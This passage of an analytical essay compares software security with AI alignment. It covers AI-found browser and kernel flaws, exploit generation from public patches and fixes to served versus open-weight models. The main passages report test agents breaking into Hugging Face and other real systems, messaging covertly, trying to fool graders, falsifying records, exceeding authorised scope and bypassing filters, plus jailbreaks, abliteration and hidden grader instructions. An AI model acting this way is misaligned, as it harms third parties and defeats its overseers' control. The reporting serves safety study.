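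With unchanged code and the same searcher, both additions are zero, and two searches are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a search finds 100 flaws and, after developers repair them, an equal search finds 40. If each search finds the same fraction of the N flaws within reach at the start, then

100 / N = 40 / (N − 100)

N ≈ 167

About 27 flaws would remain. Nobody can apply this formula to the published Firefox figures, because the searcher changed each time.

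In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that the newer model had found 81 more high-severity flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Firefox had by then undergone "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". Mythos Preview and its successors had therefore missed some flaws. But GPT-6 Cyber found fewer than the 180 high-severity flaws Mythos Preview had found, even though it was probably the stronger model. The two searches may have differed in effort and in which parts of the browser they covered, so the lower count is only weak evidence that flaws are running out.

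It also matters whether the 81 flaws were in new or old code. If they were in code written since April, Mozilla could catch such flaws by searching every change before release, as it plans to do. If they had been there for years, the earlier models had missed them, and a later model may find more. Help Net Security's report doesn't give the flaws' ages or separate new code from old. Mozilla has given ages for some of the earlier finds, including a 15-year-old flaw in how Firefox handles captions on web forms and a 20-year-old one in a system for converting documents. Mozilla chose which examples to publish, so they don't show how old the typical flaw was.

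On Linux, the number of working exploits rose almost sixfold between July and October, while spending rose less than 2.5-fold. Some of the increase may come from better use of flaws that the older model could also have found. Even so, there was no sign that the kernel's flaws were running out.

Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That is hard to test, because a flaw looks findable once someone has explained it. Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different* claims that models find things people never would, but gives no example. OpenAI's results come closer to a counterexample. In a sample of 166 exploits, its researchers found 10 techniques that were new to them and to the outside kernel experts they consulted. But these were new ways of exploiting flaws rather than new kinds of flaw, and experts might have invented them eventually.

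Even if Mozilla is right, its claim is less reassuring than it sounds. An elite researcher could have found the OpenBSD flaw at any time in 27 years, but apparently nobody looked hard enough in the right place. The models made it practical to read code closely everywhere.

Mozilla bases its optimism on how people write software. They divide a browser into parts so that they can reason about each one, which limits how complicated the browser's flaws can be. In a footnote, Mozilla accepts that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws may become more complex at least as fast as searchers improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can understand critical software.

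### Defences that held

Some older defences withstood the stronger AI models. Researchers had previously escaped from Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process in which it runs each website, by altering templates shared by many objects in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla responded by freezing the templates by default, rather than fixing each case separately. It later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Mozilla's engineers found seeing these failed attempts even more rewarding than fixing more bugs.

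Programming languages that enforce memory safety also helped, but programmers can switch off that protection where they need direct access to memory. Mythos Preview found a flaw in such unprotected code in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

None of the breaks in these reports was in a formally verified component such as the seL4 kernel. This is only weak evidence that proofs make software more secure, because most of the reported targets were ordinary programs. AI may also make proofs much more common. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

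A proof is much stronger evidence that software is secure than a search that finds no vulnerabilities. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function meant to check that two image formats match. An AI agent reading the code accepts the check and calls the function secure. But the check makes an exception for a value that means "any format", and an attacker can use that value to skip the comparison.

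### Finding flaws first

People who expect alignment to be hard can take these results as evidence that security's record made software look more secure than it was. In 2025, a forecaster might well have counted Firefox among the systems that had withstood attack. It still contained hundreds of vulnerabilities, which had survived because the people looking for them had limited time. A model that has passed every test people could think of may have just as many faults that a better searcher could find.

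An optimist can answer that Mozilla ran the better search itself and fixed what it found. Defenders have the source code, and AI companies can give them a new model before anyone else. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they eventually did from fuzzing, but warn of a difficult transition. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) said defenders had little time left to prepare before attackers had similar tools.

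Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if someone repairs it. Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across the industry in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. By June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) had concluded that repair rather than discovery was holding defenders back.

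Models can also repair vulnerabilities, but less reliably than they find them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws under varying instructions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing something else. They often blocked one way of reaching the flaw and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't remove the cause. Six flaws is a small sample of hard cases, and OpenAI says its own patches can be correct when experts guide the work.

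### Flaws that cause no crash

A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, even if every memory access is legal. For example, a database might return the wrong rows without any sign of an error. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* tested whether models could find such bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the numbers.

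The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. The model had to produce an input that gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. In half the trials, they also told the model which rule the program broke. They compared reading and testing the code, informal proofs that the code is correct, fuzzing with a model's help, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead a program down each path.

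| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

A stronger model narrowed the gap. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 15 of the 21 bugs by reading and testing the code without the rule, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memory may have helped, since the newer models recognised many of the older bugs when the researchers asked about them without showing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found 5, Opus 4.5 found 1 and Sonnet 4.5 found none. The improvement is therefore real, though Mythos 5.2 did better on the other twelve bugs, finding 10.

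The models also reported 316 bugs outside the test set, and another model judged whether these were real. Developers had already fixed or recorded 189 of them, which suggests its judgments were often right.

Researchers can also have a model write the missing rules, for example that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. In earlier work, Anthropic used an agent that worked out what functions in popular Python libraries should do and wrote tests to check whether they did it. The agent found hundreds of possible bugs, which the researchers reviewed carefully before reporting them.

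### From a program's flaws to a model's values

A fault in a model's values is more like a logic bug than a memory error. The computer does the arithmetic correctly but still produces an answer the developer wouldn't want. The optimist's lesson would carry over only if developers had a way to confirm such faults. In Anthropic's study, the researchers could compare the faulty program with a repaired one, but nobody has a repaired version of a model's values to use for comparison.

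A judge can replace the comparison, but even a small error rate can make it confirm many false faults. Suppose a search produces 1,000 suspected faults, of which 100 are real. A perfect check confirms only those 100. A judge that accepts 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones confirms 90 of each, so half the faults on the developer's list don't exist. Training the model to remove those could damage behaviour that was fine.

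A model can also manipulate a judge in ways that don't work on a memory checker. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) mentions a research model that got full marks from two of three AI graders by hiding instructions for them in file names. An exploit can pass even a clear-cut test for the wrong reason. In an early Linux run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use.

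Developers could sometimes avoid judging individual answers by comparing two runs, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. If a model gives a worried patient different medical advice after the patient mentions a favourite treatment, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. This comparison can reveal flattery or inconsistency without a definition of good advice, but it misses bad advice that the model gives both times.

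A written rule also helped in Anthropic's study, where Mythos 5 found almost twice as many bugs by reading the code when it had the rule. Where developers can write down a rule for an AI, searching for violations could work nearly as well as searching for crashes, but most of what they want from a model has no such rule.

The list of a model's faults would also have to get shorter as developers repair them. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox normally stay in place while its engineers work on the next flaw. Retraining a model has side effects, so developers would have to repeat their earlier tests after every repair. Unlike Firefox, a model might also behave differently when it detects a test.

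Mozilla's argument that software defects are finite applies poorly to a trained network, because nobody designed the network's weights in parts that people can understand. A network is already close to the situation in Mozilla's footnote, where flaws may grow more complex as fast as the ability to find them improves.

Mozilla also searched its code with an AI system far stronger than its earlier tools. The developer of the world's most capable model can search that model for flaws only with older, weaker models and the model itself. It can partly compensate by giving these models access to the weights and far more attempts than any outsider could make.

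## Delivering fixes to installed software and to served models

A fix protects people only once it is running on the computers they use. For most software, millions of owners must each install the fix, and they do so in their own time. Most people use the leading AI models through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can correct the model for all of them at once.

### How a published fix helps attackers

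After someone finds a flaw in installed software, developers write a fix, the changed code becomes public, the company ships a release with the fix, and each owner installs it. The patch gap is the time between the change becoming public and the fix reaching the machines that need it. Attackers can use this time because they can study the change to find the flaw. For example, anyone who read the line that fixed Heartbleed could see that unpatched servers didn't check the length stated in a request.

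Firefox's code is open, so its fixes are often public before the release is ready. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

Turning a repair into an attack used to be slow, specialised work. In 2017, the malicious program WannaCry began spreading around the world 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models speed this work up. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some machines still have. They gave each model 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, with working copies from before and after each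 repair. The model first had to write a program that crashed only the older copy. Claude Mythos Preview did this for 14 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes.

It then built eight working exploits in about 12 hours altogether, the first in just under an hour. If an attacker had started when Mozilla published that repair, Firefox users would still have had to wait about 18 days for the release. Claude Opus 4.8 built only two exploits.

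Keeping the source code secret doesn't prevent this. Microsoft doesn't publish the code of Windows, so the models had to compare compiled programs. From 21 repairs to the Windows kernel, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. A company that uses such ratings to decide which repairs to install first may be leaving the wrong flaws open.

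The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because the researchers told the model which change was the security fix and ran the exploits outside the full browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) removed both advantages in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and gave it a version of Firefox and only the information that was public on that version's release day. The model had to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes, then build a web page that stole a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

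GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Ament and colleagues allowed 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building the test environment and running preliminary trials.

On the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough for GLM 5.3, which also needed a flaw that nobody had made public. KIberblick says the model rediscovered this flaw unaided in every attempt. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

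Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a different test, in which a smaller version of GLM 5.3 combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into an exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention.

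### Shortening the gap

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes out with the next weekly update. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit will have it before the update in five cases out of seven, and one who needs 12 hours will have it in 13 cases out of 14. With daily updates, the slower attacker would never finish before the update, but the faster one still would half the time. Antipov (2026) points out in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that browsers need several days of testing, so daily updates may not be practical.

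Mozilla is therefore also trying to give attackers less information, and has resumed keeping regression tests private until a fix ships. These tests check that an old bug hasn't returned, so they can reveal how to trigger it. Hiding them probably helps, but Mythos Preview built its eight exploits even though Xiao and colleagues had removed such tests from the patches they used.

Another plan, which Thomas describes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, is for Mozilla to publish fixes for two kinds of Firefox flaw at different times. A full attack normally needs one flaw to take over the process that displays a page and another to escape from its sandbox. With the fixes separated, an attacker could learn only one flaw from the public changes and would have to discover the other. This will make attacks harder but won't rule them out, because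 GLM 5.3 did discover one flaw for itself.

AI searches for flaws have also given attackers many more fixes to study. Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. Mozilla has already seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found first. Finding flaws early therefore does less to protect users who update late.

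Many organisations update late. CyberScoop reports on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, a machine fixed on day 43 is exposed for 41 days. Part of the data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools and so has a reason to stress the problem, though the sample was large. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says the company analysed more than a billion repair records.

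Some devices are even harder to update. Hospitals and factories may have to wait for planned maintenance, and fixes for routers and phones often take weeks or months to arrive.

### Changing a model on the server

A served model has almost no patch gap. When the developer finds a fault, it prepares a fix (new weights, a filter or new instructions), tests it, and switches it on without users having to install anything. Attackers may notice that an old trick has stopped working, but since no users are left on the unpatched version, they can use this knowledge only if the same trick works on another model still in service.

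Developers can fix a served model quickly because it runs on their server, which has little to do with machine learning. A bank can correct its website in the same way. Attackers still break into websites, so fast delivery alone doesn't make a system secure.

OpenAI used this control in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly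 users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they didn't have to do anything to get the older model back.

The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

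None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI could fix the problem within about a day, but noticed it only after releasing the update to everyone.

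OpenAI also had a better version to return to, so it didn't have to find out whether retraining would remove the flattery. A rollback is much less useful when every earlier version has the same fault.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can also withdraw a served model completely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon got round the filters with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government learned of their report and on 12 June placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

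McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, describes a 19-day worldwide suspension ordered by the department. By Anthropic's account, the order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to the older Opus 4.8.

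Anthropic argues that the danger was small because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company was not neutral, since it wanted the controls lifted, but others could check the result by running the same test. Whatever the danger, switching the model off was much faster than agreeing on a repair.

Someone who keeps trying may still get past the filter, but the company running the model can notice repeated attempts and close the account. Anthropic also says that what gets past the new filter isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

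Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques. It is setting up a team to monitor reports of them around the clock, and plans to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a technique of the most severe kind. Quick fixes to a served model can therefore partly make up for misuse safeguards that people will keep getting around.

### Copies that nobody can correct

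None of this works for an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently gives up by releasing the weights: the ability to monitor every user, ban people who misuse the model, improve its safeguards everywhere or withdraw it.

Open-weight models are harder to fix after release than installed software. The owner of an old browser usually wants the fix, even if they are slow to install it, but a person who misuses an open-weight model has chosen a copy without safeguards and will ignore any correction.

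Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights were released, Z.ai could no longer add a safeguard to every copy. Anthropic later weakened the model's refusals with abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a direction linked with refusing. Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most normal tasks.

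A company's control over its servers helps only if the company uses that control. Ament and colleagues ran GLM 5.3 through several companies' servers, including Z.ai's own, and none of the companies blocked the attacks on Firefox. The researchers had described their work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could give the same description.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

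About four months after Mythos Preview appeared, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on one test. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the test, but it had no obvious reason to make a rival's model look almost as capable as its own, except perhaps to support its warnings about open weights.

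If the lag stays this short, a filter on the best closed model delays widespread misuse of its hacking abilities by only a few months. The delay is still useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but the median repair time is 43 days, so many will not have finished.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights also gets a copy that the developer cannot correct. A filter like the one on Fable 5 is a separate program, so it wouldn't protect anyone from the stolen model. Guarding the weights therefore matters more for a developer that relies on such filters and on being able to withdraw its models.

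### When the update is the problem

A faulty update sent to every customer at once can break all their systems. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, a memory error like Heartbleed, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction and people had to repair them by hand.

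A faulty chatbot update doesn't stop users' computers from starting, and users can return to the older version as soon as the developer restores it. But a central update can also spread a fault quickly. OpenAI took only two days to send everyone the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering.

Companies can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a small share of users first. If CrowdStrike had done this, it would have noticed its mistake almost immediately, because the first computers would have crashed. OpenAI did try its update on a small group, but the fault made the model more pleasant to use, so the results looked good. When a fault gets through such a trial, it reaches everyone who uses the model, because all the copies have the same weights.

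Customers may also depend on a model that its developer wants to withdraw. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 had to do without it for almost three weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A developer could face the same pressure to keep a dangerous model running. Open weights appeal to customers partly because no provider can change or withdraw the model, which AISI lists among their benefits.

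### Which failures a fast fix can limit

If a fault does a steady amount of harm r per day, the total before correction is roughly

harm = r × (days to notice + days to prepare a fix + days to deliver it)

Suppose a company notices a fault in 3 days and prepares a fix in 1. If delivery takes 43 days, the fault does harm for 47 days, and instant delivery would reduce this to 4. But if the company takes a year to notice the fault, instant delivery would reduce the total only from 409 days to 366.

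For software, r is not steady, because attackers learn about the flaw when the fix becomes public. A flaw may do no harm for 20 years and then become dangerous within hours, so fast delivery matters a great deal even when discovery took far longer. Correcting a served model doesn't create this danger. Its faults do most of their harm before anyone notices them, so better monitoring would usually help more than even faster delivery.

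Fast delivery is therefore a good reason to be more hopeful about misuse of served models, and about faults that users can see and report, than software security's record suggests. Fast delivery helps much less with an agent that can do lasting damage. OpenAI needed three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, whereas an agent could delete a company's only backup or send its money to a thief within minutes. Switching the agent off would prevent further damage but would not recover the data or money. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, but only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

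Being able to switch off a served model helps little if the model has a bad aim but behaves well whenever it might be caught, because its developers would see no reason to switch it off. If such a model managed to copy its weights to a computer elsewhere, they could not switch off that copy.

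## Incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked organisations unrelated to the tests. Pope's argument that training has no adversary is about the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which has no aims. But a model produced by ordinary training might search for ways round its restrictions as a human attacker would, and these incidents are the best evidence so far on whether it can.

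### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards.

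OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records for six days. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its claims about what an agent believed or wanted are based on the reasoning the agent wrote down.

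The agents were doing ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, only that vulnerability was allowed and any other method would fail. But in an estimated 30–40% of the exercises, the vulnerability can't be used to get the flag, which the test's designers didn't intend. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to isolate them from one another.

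Agents with impossible exercises began looking for other ways to pass. Some noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents and could leave messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours of the first message on 8 July, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version didn't include one. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some teams tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their own records or interfere with the scoring.

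On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents made the company's servers return private files and then run the agents' own code. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

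Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

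### Why the agents joined in

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60.

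Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing anyway by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

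In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found falsified records that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, and one described malicious code as routine diagnostics.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues could not read everything themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. This model also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than their count of the agents involved.

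### Attacks during other organisations' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises.

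The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
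- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. The targets were real, unlike the simulated outside projects in its later tests of Astra. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19.

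In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get code accepted by the maintainer of a real software project, who rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

### Three explanations

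OpenAI said in July that its models had no malicious intent and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate also thought the agent had not been trying to break things. If the agents were only pursuing a score, they should attack where an attack might help them pass and stop where it wouldn't. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments seems to have done this. It sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the target programs, and apparently stopped pursuing the network when they found no connection.

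Some agents gave up their own chances of a higher score in order to help others, so score-seeking alone doesn't explain the agents' behavior. One agent had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer, and it agreed. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which may explain this behavior.

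Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. If badly configured tests caused the attacks, closing the open connection and stating the limits clearly should stop them. In AISI's simulated tests of Astra, clearer wording almost eliminated such attacks. AISI also accepts that its test design partly enabled its own incident, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

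This explanation does not fit the Hugging Face incident well, because the agents there had explicit limits and broke through the barriers around them. OpenAI had also already tried to repair the set-up. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package store, where they were also leaving one another messages. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI worked on the flaw that had given them this access, erased the messages by switching to a fresh copy of the store, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. About a day later, agents were exchanging messages through the store again, and by 13 July they had regained administrator access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and judged it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

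The remaining explanation is that strong optimisation can produce adversarial behaviour without malice. If it is correct, agents will get round restrictions when the permitted methods fail, often switch to another route when one is closed, and make more elaborate attempts as they gain ability, time or help, unless training counteracts this.

Reinforcement learning could cause this without anyone intending it. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that during training the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In 100,000 attempts at an exercise that can't be solved by permitted means, a model with those rates would get round the restrictions about 10 times. If the grader gave those 10 attempts full marks, training would reward only them, and the model would become more likely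 to try to get round restrictions again.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its research model learned to cheat in this way. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of such incidents should determine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. That question was outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the model.

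Optimisation without malice seems the best explanation of the Hugging Face attack. It fits OpenAI's account of the motive and also explains why the agents persisted after the repair. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built the research model to misbehave, and the publicly available Sol took part too, though without its usual hacking filters. So a model can become an opponent that searches for weaknesses without anyone training it to be one. The lack of malice didn't make the work easier for Hugging Face's engineers, who had to deal with intruders that shared discoveries and adapted to obstacles.

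These agents still differed from the opponent Yudkowsky fears most, a model that hides its own aim from its developers. They mostly hid their cheating from an imaginary grader and planned it openly in their written reasoning. A developer could also remove much of their motive by removing the impossible exercises, while someone securing software has no equivalent way to remove a thief's motive.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

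AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates, which differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, measure different things. AISI included failed attempts in two exercises with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic counted only successful access to real systems across a large collection of tests.

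The 700 agents at Hugging Face don't count as 700 separate cases either, because hundreds joined after one agent posted a working method. If that agent had failed, there might have been no attack. Developers may also have missed other incidents. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but it found them only in July, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

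Tests also provide little evidence about ordinary use, where tasks are usually possible and safeguards are on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 overstepped its limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always to complete the user's task. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

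### Pauses and a shelved model

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

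OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had evidently not solved the problem, although this time it acted on the test results before release.

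Anthropic reported more progress in November. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. An escape meant using credentials or files that the testers had left outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

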